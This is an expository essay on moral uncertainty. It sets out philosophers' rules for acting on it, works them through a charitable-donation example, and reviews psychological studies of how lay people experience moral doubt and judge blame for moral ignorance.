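# How people act when they are unsure which moral view is right

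## Moral uncertainty and the rules proposed for acting on it

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral view is right, or how much weight a view deserves, even when one knows the facts. Philosophers distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which concerns the facts themselves. A driver approaching a blind junction is empirically uncertain because she can't see whether the road beyond it is clear, though she has no doubt that running someone over would be wrong. A diner choosing between steak and tofu may be morally uncertain, knowing in detail how the cow lived and died but still unsure whether animals matter morally. Learning more about cattle might not resolve his uncertainty.

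Catholic theologians in the seventeenth century argued over how to act under moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Modern philosophers took up the problem in earnest only after Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord still counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at length.

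Nearly all of this work concerns how people *should* choose, not how they *do*. A rule for choosing well might be correct even if everyone ignored it, but an account of how people choose has to be tested against their behavior. Philosophers sometimes remark on that behavior. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, writes that many people identify with the theory they like best (they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians) and try to follow it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, suspect that common sense favors dividing one's money among the views one finds plausible. They can point to Open Philanthropy, a funder that has described spreading its grants over several "worldviews", though those worldviews mix moral opinions with factual ones. Neither remark rests on an experiment, and the two can't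 both describe the same person giving away the same sum.

A *credence* is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Choiceworthiness* is how good or right an option is according to one moral view, expressed as a number where possible. MacAskill and colleagues define it as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option. Some moral views only rank options. Others also allow comparisons of the gaps between them, so that the gap between options A and B might be three times the gap between B and C. The rules below need different amounts of this information, and much of the disagreement between their defenders is about whether the information exists.

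### A donor with $100

Suppose a donor has $100 to give and two charities to choose from, one that helps people and one that helps farmed animals. Her credence is 0.7 that only humans matter morally (the humans-only view) and 0.3 that animals matter too (the animals-too view). She is certain what each charity would achieve. The table gives the choiceworthiness of giving the whole $100 to either charity, and the choiceworthiness of a smaller gift is proportional to its size.

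| Whole gift goes to | Humans-only view (credence 0.7) | Animals-too view (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Human charity | 100 | 100 |
| Animal charity | 0 | 400 |

Under *My Favorite Theory*, a person acts on the moral view they think is most likely to be right, whatever the stakes. The donor thinks the humans-only view is most likely to be right, so she gives all $100 to the human charity.

Under *maximizing expected choiceworthiness* (the expected-value rule, for short), a person multiplies an option's value under each moral view by her credence in that view, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The human charity scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100, and the animal charity scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 400 = 120. She therefore gives everything to the animal charity, even though she thinks it 70 percent likely that the gift does nothing of moral value.

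*Proportional splitting* means dividing a resource among moral views in proportion to one's credence in each. For example, a donor with $100 who has 70% credence in a view that favors a human charity and 30% in a view that favors an animal charity would give $70 to the human charity and $30 to the animal charity.

Where value is proportional to money, a follower of the expected-value rule gives everything to one cause unless the options tie, so splitting is not a cautious version of that rule. If she gives *d* dollars to animals, the whole donation is worth 100 − *d* on the humans-only view and 100 + 3*d* on the animals-too view. Weighted by her credences, its expected value is 100 + 0.2*d*, which rises with every dollar she moves to animals. The $70/$30 split has an expected value of 106, compared with 100 for giving everything to humans and 120 for giving everything to animals.

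The rules also react differently when the numbers change:

| Dollars to the animal charity | As described | Credence in animals-too view falls to 0.2 | Credence in animals-too view rises to 0.6 | Animal charity worth 300 instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Proportional splitting | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 |

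Under the expected-value rule, the whole gift switches recipients at a credence of 0.25, because 0.25 × 400 = 100. A donor whose credence rises from 0.24 to 0.26 therefore moves all $100, whereas splitting the gift would move $2. Under My Favorite Theory, the switch comes at 0.5. The last column shows *stakes sensitivity*, which is changing one's choice when more is at stake under a moral view while credences stay fixed. Only the expected-value rule has it in this example. Unlike My Favorite Theory, the expected-value rule and splitting both involve *hedging*, which is letting a view one thinks is probably false influence the choice because it might be right.

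### The case for and against My Favorite Theory

My Favorite Theory is attractive because it requires little. The donor needs to know only which view she finds most plausible and what that view favors, not how a unit of value on one view converts into units on another. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, added that the rule yields consistent choices over time, and that its main rivals either fail to do so or depend on conversions nobody knows how to make.

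Most critics of My Favorite Theory first object that it ignores how much is at stake on each view. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine someone with 51 percent credence in a view on which an act is permissible and its alternative slightly wrong, and 49 percent in a view on which the same act is gravely wrong and the alternative permissible. They think it would be reckless to act on the 51 percent view. In the donor's case, My Favorite Theory would have her give nothing to the animal charity even if its value rose from 400 to four million. Gustafsson replies that calling the stakes higher on one view than on another already compares values across views, so the objection fails if such comparisons make no sense. This reply is strong when the views have nothing in common, but weaker for the donor, because her two views agree exactly on what the human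 charity is worth.

The advice to follow one's favorite theory also depends on how theories are counted. Suppose the donor notices that her humans-only view is really three views, which limit moral concern to humans for different reasons and give slightly different advice in odd cases. Her 0.7 credence now divides into three of about 0.23. The animals-too view, still at 0.3, becomes her favorite, and all her money goes to animals, even though she is no more inclined than before to think that animals matter. MacAskill and Ord make this objection with a similar case, in which someone learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and has to reverse a decision about killing one person to save ten.

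Gustafsson and Torpman had tried to avoid this problem by counting two theories as one only if a person is certain she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. MacAskill and Ord reply that anyone who counts so finely will have a tiny credence in every theory, including her favorite. They imagine a woman who is 98 percent sure of prioritarianism (the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is) but unsure how steeply the extra weight should rise. If she spreads that 98 percent evenly over 98 versions, each gets 1 percent, so utilitarianism at 2 percent becomes her favorite and she must do what she is almost certain is wrong. Gustafsson replies that the example persuades only those who think the 98 versions belong together or who rely on a different rule, that of doing whatever is most likely to be right. If the versions do belong together, there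 is a sensible way of counting after all, and My Favorite Theory can adopt it.

The other rule, My Favorite Option, also has a problem. MacAskill and Ord describe an agent who has about one-third confidence in each of three moral views, whose rankings together form a cycle. She starts with A and swaps it for B because two of the three views favor B. For the same kind of reason, she swaps B for C, and then C for a slightly worse version of A. All three views rank that version below the original A. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump.

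In 2022 Gustafsson gave up My Favorite Theory for a reason unrelated to comparing stakes. In the problem case, someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral views. She is about to read an argument that she knows will raise her credence in one view to 0.6 and lower her credence in the other to 0.4, but she doesn't know which view will gain. Afterwards she will choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the view that gained credence and 1 on the view that lost it, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favorite Theory she takes the bold option whichever view gains credence.

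If one of the views, T, is true, the new argument has a 0.6 probability of supporting it. Assessed in advance by T's measure, the bold plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option is worth 4. The values are the same if the other view is true, so she can see beforehand that her plan is worse whichever view is right, without converting values between views. In general, the bold plan is worth 3 + 4ε, where ε is the size of the shift in credence, which is less than 4 for any shift smaller than a quarter. Gustafsson shows that My Favorite Option and several voting-style rules fail in the same way.

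This result damages the rule more than the complaint about stakes does, because a defender can't dismiss it by rejecting comparisons. But it involves a sequence of choices, so it gives no direct reason to think that the donor errs in making a single gift to the human charity.

### The case for and against maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The main argument for the expected-value rule is an analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when one is unsure of the facts, people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. MacAskill and Ord ask why moral doubt should work differently. They picture Sophie, who is certain she shouldn't eat any creature that counts as a person but is unsure whether chickens count. She can't tell whether her doubt is empirical (about what chickens can experience) or moral (about which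 experiences would make them persons). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put real effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral views even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to a dollar for a bet that returns ten dollars if the digit is a 7.

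Another of their cases has a feature that only a rule sensitive to magnitudes can capture. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is sure that welfare adds up, but thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

| Susan's choice | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if chimpanzees don't count | Value if they count fully | Expected value |
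|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan is certain that splitting the drug is slightly wrong, because it is not the best option on either view. It still looks like the only sensible choice, yet she could never make it under My Favorite Theory or My Favorite Option.

MacAskill and Ord care more about treating moral and factual uncertainty alike than about the expected-value rule itself. They would accept a risk-averse version of the rule for moral uncertainty if that turned out to be the right way to handle factual uncertainty.

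The hard part is getting the numbers. The donor's 400 is meaningful only because both her views value the human charity at 100, which gives them a common unit. Some real disagreements are like that. MacAskill and Ord give the example of ordinary utilitarianism and an otherwise identical theory on which Richard Nixon's well-being doesn't count, which are easy to compare. A utilitarian and a Kantian share no such unit, so it is unclear whether the loss of four extra lives on the one view matters more or less than the violation of a duty not to kill on the other. Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Gustafsson points out that if one unit of average well-being equals one unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism will count for almost nothing beside total utilitarianism in most choices, and any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

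Philosophers have proposed several solutions. One is to look for common ground between the moral views, as in the donor example, but this fails when there is none. Another is to suppose that all moral views measure options on a single universal scale. Gustafsson objects that there would then be two versions of utilitarianism with the same verdicts, one of which assigns every option twice as much value as the other does. No argument for utilitarianism could favor one version over the other, so deciding how much credence to give each would be as arbitrary as setting the exchange rate was.

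Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every view. The human charity then scores 1 and the animal charity 0 on the humans-only view, and the scores swap on the animals-too view. Weighted by the donor's credences, the human charity gets 0.7 and the animal charity 0.3, so her money goes back to people. The animal charity now wins only if her credence in the animals-too view is above 0.5, rather than 0.25. Both calculations maximize expected choiceworthiness with the same credences but favor different charities, so the rule is incomplete until someone fixes the scale. Lockhart's method also rescales each choice in isolation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can lead to a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every one of the agent's views.

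Some philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between moral views are meaningless, and that the expected-value rule is therefore meaningless too. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, builds a counterexample to the rule and attributes the problem to the assumption that such comparisons can be made. Gustafsson, who has abandoned My Favorite Theory, still thinks the exchange rates between views are arbitrary. But he also thinks a person who picks some and sticks to them will at least avoid plans that are worse on every view she takes seriously, so the expected-value rule might be the best available. MacAskill and Ord defend the rule only for cases where comparison is possible, which is a more limited claim than critics sometimes suppose.

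The other difficulty is that extreme views can dominate. Suppose the donor has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which soil worms matter enormously, and a worm charity is worth 1,000,000 on that view and nothing on the others. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 1,000, more than eight times that of the animal charity, so to maximize expected choiceworthiness she must give everything to the worm charity, even though she thinks the view favoring it is almost certainly false. Infinite values make the problem worse. MacAskill and Ord discuss Doug, who is 99 percent sure that he should tell a lie that will save ten lives and has 1 percent credence in a view on which lying is absolutely forbidden. If "absolutely forbidden" means infinitely bad, that 1 percent credence outweighs the ten lives. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a view on which it is infinitely bad *not* to save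 the ten, and with infinities on both sides the sum is undefined.

MacAskill and Ord mainly reply that factual uncertainty produces the same trouble. There is presumably some minute chance that going to church leads to infinite bliss, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way of dealing with that either. This is a fair defense of the analogy, but it doesn't help Doug much. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. If people ignore very small probabilities, they have to draw an arbitrary line, and many ignored risks can add up to a large one. If they cap the total value at stake, then saving a third person's life may count for less because they have already saved two others. MacAskill and Ord also suggest treating absolutist views as mere rankings, with no magnitudes that could outweigh other views. This would reduce the problem by limiting where their rule applies.

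### Splitting and bargaining

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. They think she should use proportional splitting, funding both causes in proportion to her credence in each theory. On their account, a person with moral doubts is looking for a fair compromise among the views she takes seriously, whereas under the expected-value rule she is looking for the best bet. Splitting needs no exchange rate between views. It would give the worm charity ten cents of the donor's $100.

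The rule of dividing resources among moral views in proportion to one's credence in each breaks down quickly outside charitable giving. In one example, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it. You have 10 percent credence that pushing him is right and 90 percent that it violates his rights. You can't divide the choice in that proportion, because you either push George or you don't. Many other moral choices are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to keep a promise.

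Splitting can also go wrong when the money is easy to divide. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is a grave wrong. She gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two gifts cancel out. She could have done better on both theories by funding malaria nets, which both value to some degree. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign values to these options. Spending everything on nets is worth 3 on either theory, spending everything on one theory's favored cause is worth 10 on that theory and −10 on the other, and the even split is worth 0 on both.

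The proposed repair is bargaining between imagined delegates, one for each moral view. Each delegate owns a share of the money proportional to your credence in her view, which she may spend alone or use in a deal with the others. She accepts a deal only if it gives her a better outcome than no deal. Among the possible deals, a solution from the mathematician John Nash selects the one that makes the product of the delegates' gains as large as possible. In Jane's case, both delegates get 0 without a deal, and putting everything into nets gives the highest available product, 3 × 3 = 9. Multiplying all the numbers on one theory by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same deal still wins. Bargaining therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, and a view can't dominate the decision merely because it assigns enormous stakes. The $100 donor's delegates have no deal to make, because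 moving any dollar toward animals is a loss to the humans-only delegate and moving any dollar the other way is a loss to the other delegate, so the $70/$30 split stands.

Indivisible choices are still difficult. One suggestion is to give each delegate a lottery ticket, which means a 10 percent chance that you push George to his death. Of the three philosophers, one finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to let the delegates bargain as if there were a lottery and, if they reach no deal, to do whatever the lottery would most probably have selected, which here means leaving George alone. But when there are two opposed views and no deal to make, this amounts to following the more probable view, and it has the same problem Gustafsson found. In his example of the bold and safe options, delegates who waited for the new argument would take the bold option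 each time.

The delegates could avoid this by bargaining over the whole plan beforehand. A lottery between their preferred plans would be worth 3.7 to each of them, and always playing safe is worth 4, so they would agree to play safe. The answer then depends on how much of the future the bargaining covers at once. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already raised this "problem of small worlds" against bargaining approaches. Kaczmarek and colleagues respond that one should bargain over the set of plans a person can decide on at that moment, which is sensible, if vague.

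### The view that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

Some philosophers reject all these rules because they think moral uncertainty doesn't change what a person should do. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two cooks. Carla is baking a cake and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is deciding whether to have steak for dinner. She has read the philosophy and the biology and correctly concluded that eating steak is permissible, though she can't be certain. Carla would do wrong to use the bottle even if it does contain sweetener, but Weatherson argues that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak. He admits that this position is not particularly intuitive.

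Weatherson's argument concerns what could motivate Martha to refuse the steak. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and by hypothesis she has no duty to. She would have to be moved by a wish to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Weatherson, borrowing a phrase from Michael Smith, calls that moral fetishism, since a good person pulls a drowning child out of the river for the child's sake. He supports this with an example about self-interest. Bob knows he won't enjoy the paintings in a gallery and is nearly sure that appreciating beauty does nothing for one's welfare, so he walks home without going in. Surely, Weatherson thinks, Bob isn't irrational. MacAskill and Ord think the example is slightly unfair, because visiting the gallery would take an hour. If Bob had two equally long routes home and one of them passed great architecture, they argue,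 the remote chance that beauty is good for him would seem a perfectly good reason to take that route.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that what a person ought to do does not depend on her moral credences. If it did, someone fully convinced of a terrible morality would be doing as she ought when she acted on it, and nobody could blame her. Harman's counterexample is Max, who sincerely believes that loyalty to his Mafia family obliges him to kill innocent people. He knows he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks that is enough to make him blameworthy.

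Harman also gives a milder case, in which a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Lately he has been listening to a speaker who calls it a grave wrong to teach a woman to drive, and he gives this claim 10 percent credence. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, a father who maximizes expected choiceworthiness will break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she could rightly resent him if he didn't. On this position, a person's doubts about facts still matter, but the puzzle of comparing values across moral views loses its importance because what a person ought to do doesn't depend on solving it.

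Defenders of the rules usually answer that "ought" has more than one sense. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, grants that what we should do depends in one sense on which moral view is true, but holds that in another sense it depends on how probable each view is. MacAskill and Ord say that most people in the debate mean a *rational* ought, about what it makes sense for a conscientious person to do given her doubts, and that Harman and Weatherson are attacking a moral one. MacAskill and Ord's opening case is about Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and risotto for dinner. She would enjoy them equally and thinks animals probably don't matter. Since the risotto is better on one of her views and worse on none, it is hard to believe that nothing counts against the foie gras.

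The distinction considerably weakens Harman's argument, because one can call Max's conduct reasonable given his own beliefs, in a thin sense, and still blame him for it. It is less effective against Weatherson, who objects to the kind of person who would be moved by such considerations.

On the Harman–Weatherson position, whether the $100 donor does right depends on whether animals in fact matter, and her credences of 0.7 and 0.3 make no difference. This is odd for anyone studying behavior, because an experimenter could not judge whether she chose rightly without first settling the ethics of animals.

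People's choices can be compared with what the other rules prescribe, but the result depends on the rule. Here, a *departure* means any difference between what people do and what a stated rule prescribes, and does not imply a mistake. A donor who sends $30 to the animal charity departs by $30 from My Favorite Theory, by $70 from maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the example sets it up, and not at all from proportional splitting. Rescaling the two views in Lockhart's way reduces her departure from maximizing expected choiceworthiness to $30.

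## Whether people weigh moral views at all

We can call the donor's $30 gift a departure from a rule only if we assume that she has credences in the moral views, because all three rules rely on them. According to the sceptical account, most people have no such credences.

A sceptic could argue that people who are torn over a moral question feel pulled in two directions, or haven't worked out what they care about. On this view, they don't think one answer is 70 percent likely to be true, because they don't believe there is a moral truth. Someone like this might still give $70 to one charity and $30 to another. A researcher might wrongly conclude that she was hedging by proportional splitting, when the amounts reflected how much she cares about each cause. She might have no doubt that caring about both is fine. The sceptic can add that people have no use for a rule about moral doubt if they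 don't believe such doubt has any bearing on what a person should do.

Much of the evidence on whether people weigh moral views comes from a doctoral thesis in psychology, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024). Theisen asked whether people without philosophical training distinguish moral doubt from factual doubt, what they think moral doubt is about, and whether they think a wrongdoer's moral beliefs affect how much blame she deserves. This evidence is about moral doubt itself, not inferred from studies of gambles. But participants only gave ratings and opinions, and none had to make a real choice while unsure which moral view was right.

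### Telling moral doubt from factual doubt

Theisen and Markus Germar built a questionnaire called the Moral Uncertainty Scale. They use "moral uncertainty" for any doubt about a moral judgment, and "normative uncertainty" for doubt about how to evaluate the facts, which is the narrower sense of "moral uncertainty".

The researchers began with 41 statements. Some described doubt due to missing facts ("I would need more facts to make a decision in this situation") and others described doubt about values ("I am unsure which moral view I should adhere to"). Nine philosophers who had published on the subject rated the statements for validity. Ten people without philosophical training then answered them while thinking aloud, and the researchers reworded any that proved misleading. Some philosophers had worried that the word "facts" might suggest moral facts, but the interviewees consistently took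 it to mean ordinary ones.

Next, 265 people, mostly young and all recruited through German universities, each described an action they were morally unsure about. The instructions gave examples such as visiting one's family despite the risk of infecting them, or helping a struggling classmate cheat in an exam. Participants then rated how well the statements described their own case. Since everyone had a different case, the results don't depend on one scenario.

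Factor analysis, which groups statements people tend to answer alike, gave three reliable groups: lack of information, unclear consequences and normative uncertainty. The first two concern facts. Normative uncertainty correlated at 0.47 with lack of information and 0.44 with unclear consequences, where 1 is a perfect correlation. People who doubted the facts therefore tended to doubt the values too, but not always.

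In the second study, Theisen and Germar registered their predictions in advance and wrote the scenarios themselves. Each of the 402 participants judged eight scenarios, four about an oil ship in distress and four about a company facing public criticism. The simplest company scenario offered a choice between two climate policies, one known to be 45 percent effective and the other 15 percent. A second version made the facts unclear by casting doubt on the effectiveness of the better-looking policy. A third made values conflict by offering a choice between a climate policy and a workplace safety policy, both with known effects. The fourth combined unclear facts with conflicting values.

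The same three groups of statements emerged, but the two kinds of doubt were harder to separate. Their scores now correlated at 0.78, and each manipulation also changed the score it wasn't meant to affect. The table gives the change in each score from the simplest scenario, as estimated by statistical models.

| Scenario | Factual doubt | Moral doubt | Overall certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts unclear, no value conflict | +1.32 | +1.35 | −2.05 |
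| Facts clear, values in conflict | +0.84 | +1.57 | −1.89 |
| Facts unclear and values in conflict | +0.85 | +1.28 | −1.53 |

Unclear facts alone raised the moral-doubt score almost as much as a conflict of values did. When values already conflicted, making the facts unclear barely changed the factual-doubt score. People were slightly surer of their judgment when they faced both problems than when they faced only one, perhaps because it is easier to reject a policy that may not work, even for one that serves a different goal.

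Theisen and Germar attribute much of the spillover to a general feeling of uncertainty that affects all of a person's answers. Once they adjusted for overall certainty, unclear facts on their own raised factual doubt by 0.33 points, while value conflict had no detectable effect on it. Value conflict raised moral doubt by 0.56 points, and unclear facts raised it by 0.24. The adjusted results separate the two kinds of doubt more clearly, but they are less reliable than the raw results because the scenarios themselves had changed how certain people were. Some of the spillover may also be reasonable, since a person who doesn't know whether a policy will work may begin to wonder how much risk it is morally right to take.

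People seem to recognize a kind of doubt that isn't simply a lack of facts, although they distinguish it from factual doubt only roughly. This is enough to reject the crudest form of scepticism, which holds that all moral doubt is really doubt about facts. It doesn't show that anyone has credences in moral views, since a participant can strongly agree that conflicting arguments come to mind without having any idea how likely each is to be right.

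Theisen also concludes that lay people's moral uncertainty is mostly conflict between moral requirements, and less often doubt about which of two claims is true. A nurse may be sure that honesty and kindness both matter but unsure which matters more with a particular patient. The standard rules can in principle handle her case by using her credences about how much weight kindness deserves instead of credences in rival theories. But it is much less obvious that she has such credences than that the $100 donor could say which of her two views she finds more likely.

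### How common and how strong the doubt is

Newspapers have run columns on readers' moral problems for decades, and Theisen takes their popularity as a sign that moral doubt is ordinary. Readers ask what they owe abusive parents, or how partners with unequal incomes should share costs. In a pilot for the Moral Uncertainty Scale, 47 of 49 students described an action they were morally unsure about. But columns attract people with dilemmas, and the students had been asked for an example, so we can't infer from either how often people feel moral doubt in a typical week.

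In the first study, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statement that conflicting arguments came to mind averaged 5.1, and the statement that deciding would be easier if they knew more about the effects of the action averaged 4.7. The statement that serious moral doubts would remain even if they knew everything about the situation averaged only 3.5, below the midpoint. This last statement comes closest to the definition of moral uncertainty, and participants had picked their cases because they felt unsure. Many of them apparently expected better information to remove most of the difficulty. Theisen and Germar later dropped the statement from their questionnaire because it distinguished relatively poorly between respondents, so the final version gives more weight to felt conflict.

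Half of Jabarian's philosophy thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023), sets out a framework for choosing under moral uncertainty. The other half aims to establish moral uncertainty as an empirical fact, using ethics and the philosophy of language to design survey questions. The wording matters because a respondent who says she is "unsure" about a tax may be unsure about fairness or about what the tax will do. Jabarian developed the survey through focus groups with American citizens and with philosophers, psychologists and economists, and interviewed policymakers at institutions including the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The work led to a dataset on uncertainty about worldviews and to a paper with Marc Fleurbaey and Franz Dietrich on value judgments and policy preferences. Showing that people are morally uncertain still leaves open what they do about it.

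In a recent experiment, people often reported no doubt about their moral judgments, even though most of the cases were fairly controversial. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers deliberately favored divisive cases, and in 105 of the dilemmas at least 30 percent of forum users had sided with the minority verdict. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain". Participants initially chose "certain" in 55 percent of the 4,318 judgments.

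Participants then saw how the forum had divided, how certain each side had sounded, both, or neither, and judged the case again. Those who saw only the division received no new arguments or facts about the case, but they changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9 percent of judgments, compared with 5.3 percent in the control group. Among those in the minority, the figure was 27.3 percent.

This result is hard to explain if moral verdicts merely express feelings, as some sceptics think, since learning that strangers feel differently is a poor reason to be less sure of one's own feelings. But participants may simply have conformed, which Chen and colleagues could not rule out. The experiment also didn't separate moral doubt from factual doubt, so participants may have been unsure about facts, such as whether a partner meant to be cruel.

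When participants saw how the forum was divided and how certain each side was, they were less likely to waver if the people who agreed with them sounded certain, but the certainty of the people who disagreed had no clear effect. This doesn't look like a careful weighing of evidence, because someone using the forum as evidence about the right verdict should have paid attention to how certain both sides were.

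### What people think they are unsure about

The sceptic's central claim is that people don't see their moral doubt as doubt about what is true. Theisen tested this in two studies with 182 and 183 people, again recruited largely through German universities. Participants imagined someone who was unsure about a question, for example whether a state may limit immigration, and chose which of four interpretations of that doubt fitted best. The table covers the questions that participants themselves classed as moral.

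| What the imagined person's uncertainty amounts to | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Having conflicting feelings or attitudes | 34.8% | 16.6% |
| Not knowing their own view | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| Not knowing what their society considers correct | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Not knowing the objectively correct answer | 20.2% | 11.8% |

The objective reading, which Theisen says has prevailed in the philosophical debate, came last both times. Participants who believed in objective moral truths chose it more often than others did, but they were a minority.

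The share of participants who chose the "conflicting feelings" option halved from the first study to the second, most likely because its wording changed. In the first study, the option described the person only as having conflicting feelings, intentions, emotions or attitudes, which someone who believes in moral truth could accept. The second study's version added that the uncertainty was not about which answer is correct.

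The second study is therefore the better test of scepticism, and its results support scepticism less than they first appear to. About 83 percent of responses went to interpretations on which there is a correct answer, even if it depends on the person or her society. People can have credences about such answers. Theisen cites the philosopher Dan Moller, who suggests that moral error may consist in acting against one's own deepest values. If so, the diner from the previous section could think it 30 percent likely that eating steak conflicts with his deepest values, and could weigh that risk against his desire for the steak without believing in any moral facts beyond himself.

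If, as the social interpretation holds, a person's doubt is about which answer her society accepts, a good opinion poll would largely settle it. Her moral uncertainty would then be close to uncertainty about an ordinary fact, and the argument over how to compare values across moral theories would have little relevance to it.

Participants also said how they would resolve such doubts if they had them. Getting clearer about one's own opinion accounted for 47.7 percent of responses in the first study, consulting science or philosophy for 35.1 percent, and looking to one's culture for 13.6 percent. In the remaining 3.6 percent, participants said that nobody could deliberately reduce the uncertainty.

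In the second study, Theisen asked about the aim and the method separately. The most common aim was to learn about oneself and one's views (39.7 percent), followed by learning about one's society (30.8 percent), learning about objective reality (17.0 percent) and resolving one's inner conflict (12.5 percent). The most popular method was reflecting on one's own views (35.6 percent), followed by expert advice (33.3 percent), listening to opinions from society (19.0 percent) and gut feeling (8.9 percent). Expert advice was thus chosen as a method about twice as often as learning about objective reality was chosen as an aim. These results may be compatible, since a person trying to find out what she values may still want to hear the arguments.

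These percentages are limited evidence because participants had to choose one answer from a short list and, in the main task, were interpreting somebody else's doubt. Some of the questions, such as whether human trafficking is wrong, leave hardly any room for doubt. People may also act differently when they are in doubt than they say they would.

Even the 17 percent who chose conflicting feelings may be weighing something. Theisen draws on the philosopher Nicholas Makins, who argues that what others call moral uncertainty can be ambivalence, a conflict between attitudes that differ in strength and stability. The philosophers Robinson and Steele treat the problem as a choice with several objectives, much as someone planning a holiday weighs sunshine against cost without thinking that either is the true objective. This lets them represent strategies such as hedging without assuming any moral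 facts.

In its simplest form, this approach can't distinguish a person who is torn between two views from one who is confident that a compromise between them is right. Most experiments have the same problem, because when someone picks a middle option in a dilemma, they show how much weight she gave each side but not whether she gave it because she was unsure. Theisen recommends measuring how certain people are separately from how much they think is at stake, in language that doesn't presuppose that there are moral truths. If an experimenter tells participants to suppose that a moral theory has a 70 percent probability of being correct, some may take this as a statement about ordinary facts and others may be unable to make sense of it.

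### Moral ignorance and blame

The sceptic also claimed that people don't think moral doubt bears on what a person should do. Theisen and the philosopher James Andow approached this claim through blame. They started from Harman's argument that if people ought to act on their moral beliefs, a sincere belief in something terrible would excuse acting on it. They asked whether lay people regard *moral ignorance*, meaning certainty in a false moral view, as an excuse.

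Each of 251 participants read a list of 39 actions and picked five they morally rejected. For each action, they rated how wrong it was and how much blame the person who did it deserved, then read new information and rated both again. In four of the five trials, the new information described the wrongdoer's moral ignorance. The descriptions varied in whether she had fulfilled her duty to examine her view, for instance by discussing it with people who disagreed, and in whether the moral evidence available to her was biased. The fifth trial was a control that measured how much people's ratings change simply because they rate twice.

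Overall, people did not treat ignorance as an excuse, and learning that a wrongdoer had a mistaken moral view could make them blame her more. Blame fell for the most sympathetic wrongdoer, who had examined her view properly but been misled by biased evidence. However, it fell only 0.15 standard deviations more than in the control trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In the other three combinations, blame rose relative to the control by between 0.09 and 0.39 standard deviations, and two of these increases were statistically significant.

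Participants were more lenient when they didn't blame the wrongdoer for holding the belief and when they found the moral question difficult, which is some evidence that ignorance might sometimes excuse wrongdoing. Theisen and Andow suggest that wholly blameless ignorance might be an excuse, but that none of their descriptions made the wrongdoer seem blameless enough.

To apply this result to moral uncertainty, Theisen treats ignorance as the limiting case of doubt. If being 100 percent sure that children need physical punishment doesn't excuse a parent who hits them, being 80 percent sure presumably doesn't either. But people may see the two parents differently. Total conviction in a repugnant view suggests a bad character, and observers may be blaming the parent for that character. A parent who has misgivings shows at least some sensitivity to what is wrong with hitting a child. Theisen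 concedes that people might judge doubters more leniently than the ignorant, and recommends testing descriptions of both.

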